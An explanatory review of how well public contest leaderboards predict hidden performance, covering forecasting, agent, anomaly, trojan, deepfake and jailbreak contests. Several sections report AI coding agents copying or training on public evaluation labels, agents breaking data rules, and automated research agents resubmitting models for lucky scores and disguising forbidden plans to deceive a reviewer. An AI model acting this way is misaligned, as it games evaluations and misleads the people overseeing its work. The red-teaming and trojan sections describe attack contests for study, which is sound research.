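In other contests, the private data came from a later period. The trading firm Optiver asked for predictions of the closing prices of hundreds of stocks, then scored the final entries on prices from after the submission deadline. Public scores became nearly perfect during the contest, while private scores improved only slightly. Bönisch and Losaria treat this gap as a warning about overfitting. Overfitting may explain part of it, but markets also change, and we can't tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed.

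The ranking changes in the M5 contest on forecasting Walmart sales are easier to interpret, and came mainly from distribution shift. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05 because it raised their public scores and because sales had risen every June in earlier years. Sales didn't rise in June 2016, and some of the public top 100 fell far down the ranking, while more cautious teams rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. The teams using multipliers had reacted to feedback, but they had fitted a real trend in the public period rather than sampling noise. If the same days had been split at random, the multiplier would have worked on the private data too.

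### A contest for AI agents with 11 test cases

The widest mismatch between public and hidden rankings comes from a 2025 contest at CODS, a data science conference in India. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams improved AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment. The contest had separate tracks for planning the work and carrying out the plan. The public score came from 11 scenarios, and the hidden score came from 11 others involving types of equipment that had not appeared in the public phase.

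In the execution track, the correlation between the 13 teams' public and hidden scores was −0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The public leader fell from 72.73% on the public scoring to 45.45% on the hidden scoring, while two other teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%. Patel and colleagues conclude that the public scores did not predict hidden performance.

The data are too limited to support such a strong conclusion. The leader's scores correspond to success in 8 of 11 scenarios and then 5 of 11, a fall of 27 percentage points. If the true success rate were 60% both times, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 21 points, so this fall isn't unusual. With only 13 teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5. Chance could therefore explain the mismatch without any overfitting, and the change in equipment may also have contributed.

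The planning track had a correlation of 0.69, but the average score fell by 11.3 points. The organisers carried forward each team's best public submission, so some of the fall is probably due to selection. The rest may be due to harder scenarios or unfamiliar equipment. An entry with only cosmetic changes to the organisers' template also tied for the best public planning score, so the public scores couldn't be used to tell good work from very little work.

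The contest gave the public score 60% of the weight in each track and the hidden score 30%, so the less trustworthy score counted twice as much. A third measure was supposed to count for 10%, but it had almost no effect because the organisers computed it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place.

### Hidden attempts and grading errors

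A leaderboard can also mislead if a contestant makes many attempts and publishes only the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a commercial leaderboard that ranks language models by the votes of visitors who compare their answers. It reports that a few companies could test many versions privately and choose which result to publish. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4.

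If 27 versions are equally good, the best score among them will on average be about two standard errors above its true value. This happens even if nobody reacts to earlier scores, so it is selection rather than adaptive overfitting. The union bound from the previous section accounts for this, but only if readers know there were 27 attempts. The versions will also differ in real quality, so choosing the best scorer is sensible. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove the inflation.

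Mistakes in the scoring software can also change rankings. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined a public leaderboard on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points in airline customer service tasks. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger it. The grader therefore scored only 51% of that agent's conversations, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing conversations under the benchmark's own rule, the two agents tied. A larger test set or a cap on submissions would not have fixed this error.

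### When agents can see the labels

People increasingly leave the trial and error to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau et al., 2026) tested what such agents do when a user keeps demanding a better score. In a small first experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to predict income from census data. The agents had 600 training cases and 200 public evaluation cases with labels, while another 200 cases stayed hidden. In all ten runs, the agent eventually used the public labels as a shortcut. Public accuracy reached 100%, but hidden accuracy stayed near 81%.

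The main experiment ran 13 agents three times each on 34 tasks based on Kaggle data, for a total of 1,326 runs. Each run lasted up to 30 rounds, and after every round a simulated user reported the public score and pressed for a higher one. Chen and colleagues counted 403 runs, or 30%, in which the agent exploited the public labels. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, without explaining the difference.) The exploitation occurred on every task, and 12 of the 13 agents did it at least once.

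The agents had the labels in a file in their workspace and didn't have to reconstruct them from feedback, as the boosting attack does, so these results don't measure leakage through scores. In 53% of the exploitative rounds the agent copied the labels into its answers, and in 47% it trained on them. Only about 10% involved tuning settings on the evaluation cases, which is closest to what ordinary contestants do with a leaderboard. A contest can prevent the copying and the training by keeping its labels on its own server. But the experiment shows that many agents will take such a shortcut if the organiser leaves it open.

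More capable agents exploited the labels more often. The rank correlation between capability and exploitation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all 30. But the sample was 13 models from four families, and the correlation may partly reflect how different companies train their models. OpenAI's GPT models exploited the labels in 61% of runs and Anthropic's Claude models in 27%, while the Llama models and DeepSeek R1 rarely did.

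An explicit prohibition helped a great deal in a small follow-up by Chen and colleagues, who ran four agents once each on three tasks under each version of the instructions. With the usual instructions, all 12 runs were exploitative. A reminder to treat the labels as part of a held-out test set reduced this to nine, and a direct ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to one. With so few runs, the true rate under the ban could still be as high as 38%. In one run with only the reminder, on a task about recognising old Japanese characters, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the labels but then copied them into its answers.

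### When breaking the rules really improves the model

The private score reveals when an agent has copied public labels, because the copied answers don't help on new cases. Training on forbidden data can be harder to detect. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, without pressing them for a higher score. The agents could train on flights from 2005 and check their progress on 100,000 labelled flights from 2006. The final score came from a million other flights from 2006, which the agents never saw.

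Only ten of 312 runs broke the data rules, but these included the seven highest scores. Five used the labelled 2006 flights for training, and the other five used features calculated from the whole batch of flights to be scored. Excluding the ten runs lowered the best AUC (the probability that a model ranks a late flight above a punctual one) from 0.829 to 0.770.

The hidden test did not catch these violations and could even have rewarded them, because more data from the right year can produce a model that really is better on other flights from that year. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how each program used the data. The entrant with the best hidden score had broken the rules, and an organiser who judged by that score alone would have paid them the prize.

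The runs that followed the rules showed hardly any adaptive overfitting. An agent could run up to 40 experiments, but the evaluation set had 100,000 cases, so the agent's score on it predicted the hidden score very well. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked the best of several runs by evaluation score, they did almost exactly as well as if they had picked by hidden score. On flights from 2007, however, the models kept only a third of their improvement over the starting program. As with M5, the change of period hurt performance far more than the reuse of the evaluation data did.

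The experiment also found that scores varied by chance between runs, which a larger test set cannot reduce. Each combination of agent software and language model ran 52 times under the same conditions. The scores within a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the six combinations differed by at most 0.0095. In a comparison of two combinations that used the same language model, with three runs each, the weaker one would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

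The hidden test was accurate, with a standard error of about 0.0005. The variation came from the agents, which produced better or worse programs from one run to the next. An organiser who wants a good program can therefore trust that the highest-scoring permitted entry is good. But if two teams enter one run each from different agents, the result is weak evidence of which agent is better.

### Automated alignment researchers

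*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a safety contest among AI agents. It covered ten faults of language models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods to reduce one fault in a small open model. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, and submitted it to a separate evaluator. The result went onto a leaderboard visible to the whole team, and the team repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

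The agents optimised a combined score on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The combined score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on just one benchmark. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and received a score for each, but never saw the test questions, so labels could leak only through the scores. Leakage was easier because the benchmarks averaged only about 200 test examples and each team had roughly 150 methods scored.

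Chen and colleagues held out one more benchmark for each fault and did not mention it to the agents. They ran an audit with Petri, a tool in which one AI model generates new situations to provoke the fault and a judge model grades the conversation. They also applied the methods to larger models.

For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The selected methods also did better in the audit in almost every comparison, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The audit is the cleaner test because Chen and colleagues had used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading methods to audit. For some faults, the held-out benchmark was also another part of a benchmark the agents had optimised. Beating an untrained model shows that some of the improvement was real, but not that the leaderboard score measured it accurately.

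The gains transferred only when the agents optimised several benchmarks together. A team that worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% and −12% on two others, so the model got worse on one of them. Chen and colleagues then had three teams each optimise a different jailbreak benchmark. The median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, but each team's winning method made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks the team had not optimised.

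This could be adaptive overfitting to particular questions, or the methods could have learned only one benchmark's style of attack. Fresh questions in the same style would have distinguished the two, but Chen and colleagues didn't test any. They did find that one of the three jailbreak benchmarks rewarded excessive refusal. Methods that failed a check for it closed 80% of the gap on that benchmark, while methods that passed closed 29%.

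For two faults, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard. Audit scores range from 1 for the safest behaviour to 10 for the worst.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile (near the bottom) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

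Nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. For deception, the winner did no better than a method from the middle. The top half of the ranking may mostly reflect luck or overfitting, but Chen and colleagues point out that small models with half an hour of training may have little room to improve. Four methods for each of two faults are too few to tell which explanation is right.

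The evaluator also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, but given the size of its tests, it could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods therefore passed, even though they all lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so part of their lead comes from selecting the top score.

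Some agents tried to exploit the noise. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of these were the same model submitted again in the hope of a higher score. One agent described its plan as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the reviewer. Only the repeated submissions ever worked, and one of them reached the top three on its leaderboard.

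## Do detectors that win contests work on new data?

Winning detectors usually do almost as well on new cases from the contest's own source as they did in the contest, but often much worse on cases from elsewhere. Deepfake contests give the clearest evidence, because several organisers scored the same entries on both kinds of data. In anomaly detection and the search for hidden backdoors, the contests' own test cases or scoring rules often reward something other than detection.

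### Anomalies that someone has to choose

An anomaly detector monitors a stream of measurements, such as a heartbeat or the load on a server, and raises an alarm when something unusual happens. Such detectors are most valuable for failures that nobody foresaw. But a contest needs an answer key, so the organiser has to decide beforehand which events count as anomalies. The organiser can use past failures, but those are already known. The organiser can also insert artificial ones, but a detector may then pick up traces of the insertion, as in the contest on extraterrestrial signals. Either way, a high score is weak evidence that a detector will catch kinds of anomaly the organiser didn't think of.

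Detectors have been hard to test even on known kinds of anomaly. For years, researchers compared them on a few public collections of time series, mainly from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a research group that had recorded server behaviour. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) identified four flaws in these collections and argued that much of the field's apparent progress may be an illusion.

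Wu and Keogh found that one line of basic MATLAB code can solve many of the cases, which they call trivial. For the Yahoo collection, their line flags a reading when its jump from the previous reading exceeds a threshold, which can depend on the size and spread of nearby jumps. Versions of this line solved 316 of the 367 series, or 86%, and a fixed threshold was enough for 193 of those 316.

Wu and Keogh used the labels to search for the best constants for each series separately, so the 86% is not a fair score for a real detector, which would have to choose its settings without knowing the answers. But the exercise shows that most of the anomalies are easy to spot, so finding them is little evidence that a complicated neural network is a good detector.

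Some series also contain far too much anomalous data. In several NASA series, one continuous anomaly takes up more than half of the test data, whereas real anomalies are rare. Many anomalies also make scores hard to interpret. Wu and Keogh imagine a pump that weakens a little more on each of ten nights and spoils a batch each time. A detector that catches only the first night could save ten batches, and one that catches only the last could save one, but both find one anomaly out of ten.

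The labels can be wrong too. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserve a label just as much, including Independence Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict officers over the death of Eric Garner. The anomaly on the day of the marathon was due to the clocks changing. A detector that found the protests and several unlabelled holidays would have scored zero, with those detections counted as false alarms, even though it was working well.

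The remaining flaw is that anomalies often come near the end of a recording, because many machines run until they fail and recording stops soon after. In part of the Yahoo collection, the last anomaly tends to come so near the end that a program that always flags the final reading has an excellent chance of being right.

None of these flaws involves repeated scoring or distribution shift, and a private test set drawn from the same collection would share them.

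### One anomaly per series

Wu and Keogh built a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, which now has 250 series. Each test series contains exactly one anomaly, and the detector must output the anomaly's most likely location. Its score is the share of series for which that location is correct. A contest at the data-mining conference KDD used this format in 2021.

To make the labels more reliable, Wu and Keogh often used evidence that the detector isn't given. For example, one recording of a patient's pulse contains a subtle irregularity that is hard to identify with confidence, but an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time shows one abnormal heartbeat at that point and no others. Other anomalies are artificial but plausible. In a recording of the right foot of someone with a limp, they replaced one step with a step from the left foot, and nine out of ten volunteers could find it by eye.

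Because each series in the archive contains exactly one anomaly, a detector only has to locate it, not decide whether one exists, so the score doesn't measure false alarms. Wu and Keogh accept this and say that false alarms need a separate test. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) points out that the archive is also limited to series with a single variable. A power plant or a spacecraft has many sensors, whose readings may be unusual only in combination. Good new data are hard to get. Wu and Keogh asked hundreds of research groups for datasets and received none.

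### A scoring rule that rewards guessing

Good data don't help if the scoring rule is poor. Many papers on anomaly detection report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged points that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous points that the detector flags). Most of these papers first applied a rule called point adjustment, which counts every point in a continuous anomaly as detected if the detector flags any of them.

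Point adjustment has a sensible motive, since one alarm may be enough to send an engineer to look, but it has a large effect on the score. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), a detector flags a fifth of the anomalous points and has an F1 of 0.32. The same predictions score 0.85 with point adjustment.

Point adjustment raises the scores of random guesses even more. Suppose a series of 10,000 points has 1,000 anomalous ones, in five stretches of 200. A program flags 2% of all points at random. The chance that it misses a whole stretch is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, so with point adjustment it gets credit for about 982 of the 1,000 anomalous points. It also flags about 180 of the 9,000 normal points. Its precision is 982 / (982 + 180) ≈ 0.85, its recall is 0.98, and its F1 is about 0.91. Without the adjustment, it would get credit for about 20 anomalous points,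 and its F1 would be about 0.03.

Random guessing can score well under point adjustment when anomalies are long, because long anomalies are easy to hit by accident, and the older collections have many of them. Kim and colleagues tested random scores on real benchmarks in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021). On data from a water treatment testbed, random scores had an F1 of 0.97 with point adjustment and 0.22 without it. With the adjustment, they beat the published methods on four of five datasets. The random scores used no feedback from the test set and were not tuned to it, so they would do just as well on new data of the same kind.

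Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter rule that credits a whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of its points. In the example above, a program that flags 2% of points at random would almost never flag 20% of a 200-point stretch.

### Newer scores and the best of many tries

Researchers have since adopted several other replacements for point adjustment. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether detectors with no skill can still do well under these replacements. Lyu compared random scores with six real detectors on each series and counted how often the random scores reached at least 90% of the best real detector's result, first with one random attempt and then with the best of several.

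The table gives the results on the UCR archive for four of the scores. Affiliation-F1 gives credit for alarms close to an anomaly. AUC here is the probability that a detector ranks an anomalous point above a normal one. VUS-ROC is a version of AUC that allows for small errors in timing, and VUS-PR does the same for precision and recall.

| Score | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
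| Affiliation-F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Adjustment only above K = 20% | 1% | 4% | 7% |

The new scores mostly resist guessing when a detector gets one attempt, but some fail badly when it gets many. The two VUS scores differ because anomalies are rare. A random detector has an AUC of about 0.5 on average, but when a series has only one short anomaly, the result varies widely between attempts, and the best of 41 can be very high. Precision can vary much less because only 0.34% of points in a typical series are anomalous, so most of what a random detector flags is normal.

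The test gives the guesser an advantage that a well-run contest would not, because Lyu picks the best attempt separately for each series, while a contestant normally has to submit one method for all of them. Averaged over 250 series, a random detector's luck would nearly cancel out. The result is therefore a warning mainly for papers that choose settings series by series, and for leaderboards that publish a score for each series. Such scores, like the task-level feedback that Allouah and Duchi studied, give contestants many more chances to get lucky.

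The safest score also depends on the data. On Numenta's collection, the best of 41 random attempts rivalled the real detectors on a quarter of the series, even under VUS-PR. On the server data, random attempts rarely did under either VUS score, because the real detectors were so strong.

Better scoring has not settled which detector is best. In Lyu's comparison, the replacement scores ranked the six real detectors in largely the same order overall, but on 84% of the UCR series they did not all rank the same detector first. That figure is rough because the comparison included only six real detectors. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that point adjustment and Numenta's own score, both still widely used, can reward random predictions. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, presented at a conference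 in 2026, concludes that nobody yet knows which methods work best, largely because of poor evaluation.

### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model. The model behaves normally until it receives a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and then produces the output the attacker chose. A contest on finding backdoors has the same problem as one on finding anomalies, because the organiser has to plant them and may leave traces that a real attacker would not.

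The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, used image classifiers and had three tracks. In the detection track, contestants received networks labelled clean or trojaned and had to classify new ones. In the analysis track, they had to give details of the backdoor, including a reconstruction of the trigger. In the third track, they built trojaned networks designed to evade the organisers' detector.

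Only the analysis track required contestants to find a trigger. In the detection track, they could train a classifier on the labelled networks, and it could succeed by using any statistical trace that planting the trigger had left in the weights or outputs. The classifier would score about as well on new networks made the same way. Its score might fall sharply on a network from an attacker who used a different method, especially one who tried to remove such traces, as contestants in the third track did.

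The 2023 edition switched to language models, and contestants had to identify the triggers themselves. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, each a piece of text that makes it produce a specific harmful output, and gave contestants the outputs. One part of the score, recall, measured how closely their answers resembled the planted triggers. The other measured how often their answers made the model produce the intended output, whether or not they resembled the planted text.

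*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reports that contestants found it much easier to force the outputs than to recover the triggers. The best recall was about 0.16, roughly what a contestant could get by submitting random sentences similar to the example triggers. The leading methods therefore found inputs that forced the outputs, but almost none of the triggers the organisers planted.

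This can happen because many inputs lead a language model to any given output, most of them by accident. Finding one of these accidental inputs does little to show whether an attacker has tampered with a model, since an untouched model may have them too. The contest would have looked like a success if it had not scored recall separately.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020, separates overfitting from distribution shift unusually well. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton et al., 2020) describes how Facebook paid actors to appear in videos and then swapped their faces with several programs. The 2,114 teams on Kaggle could train on about 119,000 of these clips. The public leaderboard used 4,000 clips of other actors. The private test set had 10,000 clips, half made in the same way with yet more actors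 and half taken from the internet.

Facebook announced results of 82.56% for the best entry on the public data and 65.18% for the winner on the private data. The contest ranked entries by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the entry gave to the correct answer. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, had a private log loss of 0.428, and e^(−0.428) is 65.2%. So the 65% seems to be the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that his detector gave to the correct answer. Neither percentage is probably the share of videos classified correctly, although people often quote both as accuracies. Answering "50%" for every video would score 50% on this scale, with a log loss of 0.69.

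The scores on the two halves of the private test set show that the drop from 82% to 65% was not caused by overfitting to the leaderboard. Here are the five prize winners in their final order, with each log loss converted to a probability in the same way.

| Entry | New contest-style videos | Internet videos |
|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 (82.0%) | 0.661 (51.7%) |
| WM | 0.179 (83.6%) | 0.681 (50.6%) |
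| NTechLab | 0.170 (84.3%) | 0.704 (49.5%) |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 (82.8%) | 0.683 (50.5%) |
| The Medics | 0.216 (80.6%) | 0.662 (51.6%) |

On contest-style videos for which teams had received no scores, the winners did about as well as the best entry had done on the public leaderboard. Almost all of the drop in performance came from the internet videos. The comparison is imperfect because the private contest-style clips had some new visual filters and didn't include one face-swapping program used in the public set. Still, there is little sign that repeated scoring on the public leaderboard did much harm, even with thousands of teams.

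The detectors' log loss scores on internet videos are close to what a constant answer of "50%" would get, but they could still partly tell fakes from genuine videos. The best AUC on internet videos was 0.734, which means that the detector ranked a fake above a genuine video almost three times out of four. Log loss also heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. When the threshold for Seferbekov's detector was set high enough to catch only a tenth of the internet fakes, 98% of the videos it flagged were fake. An investigator could use such a detector to decide which videos to examine first, but could not rely on its stated probabilities.

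The ranking stayed broadly similar on new data but changed near the top. Dolhansky and colleagues found that entries with good public scores tended to have good private scores, and that entries that did well on contest-style videos also tended to do well on internet videos. But according to Facebook's announcement, the five winners had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard, so most of the prizes would have gone to other teams if they had been awarded by public rank.

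Among the five winners, the order on contest-style videos is almost the reverse of the order on internet videos. NTechLab was best on the former and worst on the latter. The teams won on their combined score, so a winner that was weaker on one kind of video had to be stronger on the other. This selection can reverse the order among winners even if, across the whole field, teams that did better on one kind also tended to do better on the other. The reversal therefore doesn't show that skill on one kind harms skill on the other. The final margins were also tiny, with only 0.0005 in log loss between first and second place.

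### New faces and new sources

A smaller contest measured the two kinds of loss in steps. *DFGC 2022* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which some teams made deepfakes and others built detectors. The public leaderboard used the teams' deepfakes of 20 people. One part of the final test used the same face-swapping methods on 20 different people, and another used clips from face-swapping apps and YouTube. The table shows the AUC for four of the eight teams that reached the end, and the average for all eight.

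| Team (final place) | Public set | New faces, same methods | Apps and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| HanChen (1st) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| jiachenlei (4th) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| xwj (7th) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| walk_at_zoo (8th) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Average of all eight | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The average fell by 4 points with new faces and by another 12 with new sources. Feedback can explain at most part of the first drop. The new faces may have been harder, and the organisers had invited finalists based on their public scores, which favours teams whose scores were lucky. Peng and colleagues roughly measured this luck by having the top three teams retrain their detectors. The best retrained versions came within 0.02 of the original public scores.

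The second drop was much larger and very uneven. The last-placed team's detector had the best score on new faces and would have won without the clips from apps and YouTube. On those clips it did worse than guessing, because it called 83% of the genuine ones fake. Most of these clips showed scenes from films and television, while the contest's own recordings showed people indoors under fairly controlled conditions.

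### The SAFE Challenge

By 2025, commercial programs could generate a whole video from a picture and a description, so forgers no longer needed to swap faces. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports on the SAFE Challenge, which tested detectors on such videos. The organisers collected genuine footage from 21 sources, including drones, lectures, sports and dashboard cameras. They took synthetic videos from 13 generators and matched the content of most of these videos to the genuine footage, so that a detector could not succeed by learning which subjects synthetic videos tend to show.

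Contestants submitted programs and never saw the videos. Each team could make three submissions a day. The public leaderboard covered six of the generators and about half of the genuine sources, and it showed a separate score for each without naming them. It left out the other sources and generators until the end. About 12 teams made more than 600 submissions over 90 days.

The best detector, from the University of Naples, had an AUC of 0.93 on the full test set, against 0.74 for an older detector that the organisers used as a baseline. The averages for the top five teams show where the detectors lost ground:

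| | On the public leaderboard | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| AUC by generator | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| AUC by genuine source | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Tuning to the leaderboard is unlikely to explain the 10-point gap between generators. The leaderboard did give detailed feedback, which is the easiest kind to exploit, but contestants got the same kind of feedback about genuine sources, and the detectors did equally well on the genuine sources that were withheld. Teams also averaged only about 50 submissions each across two tasks.

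A more likely explanation is that the withheld generators were harder to detect. Three of them worked differently from all the public ones. One animated a person to match a soundtrack, and two simulated physical scenes such as city driving. But the four withheld generators of the ordinary type averaged only 0.86, so the difference in type explains only a small part of the gap. The newest of these four, Seedance, scored 0.77, while another, from Runway, was easier to detect than any public generator. With so few generators in each group, one or two difficult ones can move the average by several points.

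Contestants knew even the public generators only through anonymous scores, so those weren't really "seen" either. The Naples team had trained on none of the 13 generators. Another team, DASH, trained on synthetic videos from a single program and still reported an AUC of 0.88 overall. This is more encouraging than the gap alone, since some of what a detector learns from one generator can carry over to others.

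Ordinary editing worsened detection as much as a new generator did. In a second task, the organisers altered some of the same videos in 14 ways. The top teams' average AUC was 0.88 on the unaltered videos, 0.77 after compression with the common H.264 format, 0.72 with added visual noise, and 0.62 for videos filmed off a screen. The altered videos came from the same generators and genuine sources as the unaltered ones, so the alterations caused almost all of the loss. These losses matter in practice because social media platforms compress nearly everything people upload.

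AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in use. At the threshold the Naples team chose, its detector caught 84% of synthetic videos and wrongly flagged 12% of genuine ones. Suppose a platform receives a million videos, 1% of them synthetic. The detector would catch 8,400 of the 10,000 synthetic videos but would also flag 118,800 genuine ones, so only about one flagged video in 15 would be synthetic. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but Trapeznikov and colleagues found that no entry could work with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

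### Fakes that people actually shared

Even a contest with withheld generators uses videos that its organisers made or selected. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested existing detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents on social media, most of them fake. Among 12 academic detectors, the best AUC was 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos. The best result on internet videos in Facebook's contest five years earlier was almost the same as the video figure, but the two collections are too different to compare directly, and fakes had become more convincing since. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) also found that many leading detectors do much worse on videos from modern generators.

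Commercial tools did better on images, where four of nine had an AUC above 0.94. On videos, the best of three reached only 0.78. Companies keep their methods secret, so it is hard to say why they did so well on images, but Lin and colleagues point to regular updates and more varied training data. If a contest-winning team stops work after the prize, its detector gets no further updates or training data.

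The comparison also included general-purpose AI models, and GPT-5 had the highest AUC of all, with 0.97 for images and 0.85 for videos. These scores may not reflect skill at spotting forgeries, because journalists or fact-checkers had already checked every item in the collection, and Lin and colleagues note that paid models can look up information online. A model could give the right answer by finding an article about a famous fake, or by having seen one in training, without detecting anything in the image. It couldn't do this for a new fake that nobody has written about yet.

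## What do contests to break a model's safeguards measure?

An attack contest measures how hard it was for a particular group of people to make a model break its rules, given their time and pay. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness. If nobody succeeds, we learn much less, because the next attacker may be more skilled, better paid or more patient. The results are fairly good for ranking models that the same people attacked at the same time, but poor for predicting how often attacks will succeed elsewhere.

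### Why a success says more than a failure

A successful attack leaves a record that anyone can check, and it shows that the safeguards can be broken, no matter how many earlier attempts failed. A failed search is harder to interpret. Suppose contestants make 3,000 attempts and all of them fail. If later attacks were random draws from the same source, the organiser could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would succeed, because a success rate of one in 1,000 would produce 3,000 straight failures only about 5% of the time. But attacks aren't random draws, because attackers study the target, copy each other and repeat whatever works. A single discovery can therefore defeat a model that withstood thousands of attempts.

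Anthropic has seen that results depend heavily on who attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of filters that people in a paid testing programme attacked with about 569,000 queries. Nobody in the programme found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Experts outside the programme found such methods, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

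### The agent contest of 2025

Gray Swan ran what was then the largest public attack contest on AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The main sponsor was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies also contributed money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Participants chatted with agents built on 22 language models, without knowing which model they were talking to. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent a job, simulated tools and some rules, and the participant had to make the agent break a particular rule. One agent was a medical clerk that was not allowed to show a patient anyone else's records. Another sold insulin and was not allowed to charge more than the legal maximum of $35 a vial.

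In Gray Swan's contest (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break models' safeguards, about 62,000 of which succeeded. Participants broke every model in every scenario. An automatic judge ruled on each claimed break, and the UK institute reviewed appeals. Gray Swan awarded $171,800 to 161 people, or less than $3 per break.

These figures cover seven of the 22 models on Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*. The last column is the *attack success rate*, here the number of breaks divided by the number of chats.

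| Model | Breaks | Chats | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 1,636 | 112,513 | 1.45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,942 | 120,639 | 1.61% |
| GPT-4o | 2,434 | 100,527 | 2.42% |
| o3 | 361 | 14,724 | 2.45% |
| o3-mini | 3,083 | 72,932 | 4.23% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3,403 | 57,904 | 5.88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5,000 | 77,145 | 6.48% |

The highest rate is about 4.5 times the lowest, far more than chance would produce with so many chats. Smaller differences are less reliable. For example, OpenAI's o3 joined near the end, when participants had already worked out good attacks, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its rate.

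The leaderboard also records when a single person had first broken a model in every scenario of a weekly wave. In the first wave, someone did this to Llama 3.3 70B on the opening day and to both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet within four days. In the second wave, someone had done it to both Claude versions by the morning after the wave opened. The better safeguards therefore delayed determined attackers by only a few days.

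### What a rate of 1.45% means

The top row of the table gives 1,636 / 112,513 ≈ 0.0145. If every chat were an independent try with that chance of success, the chance of at least one break in 100 tries would be

1 − (1 − 0.0145)^100 ≈ 0.77.

A rate that sounds low would thus give an attacker a 77% chance of getting through within 100 tries.

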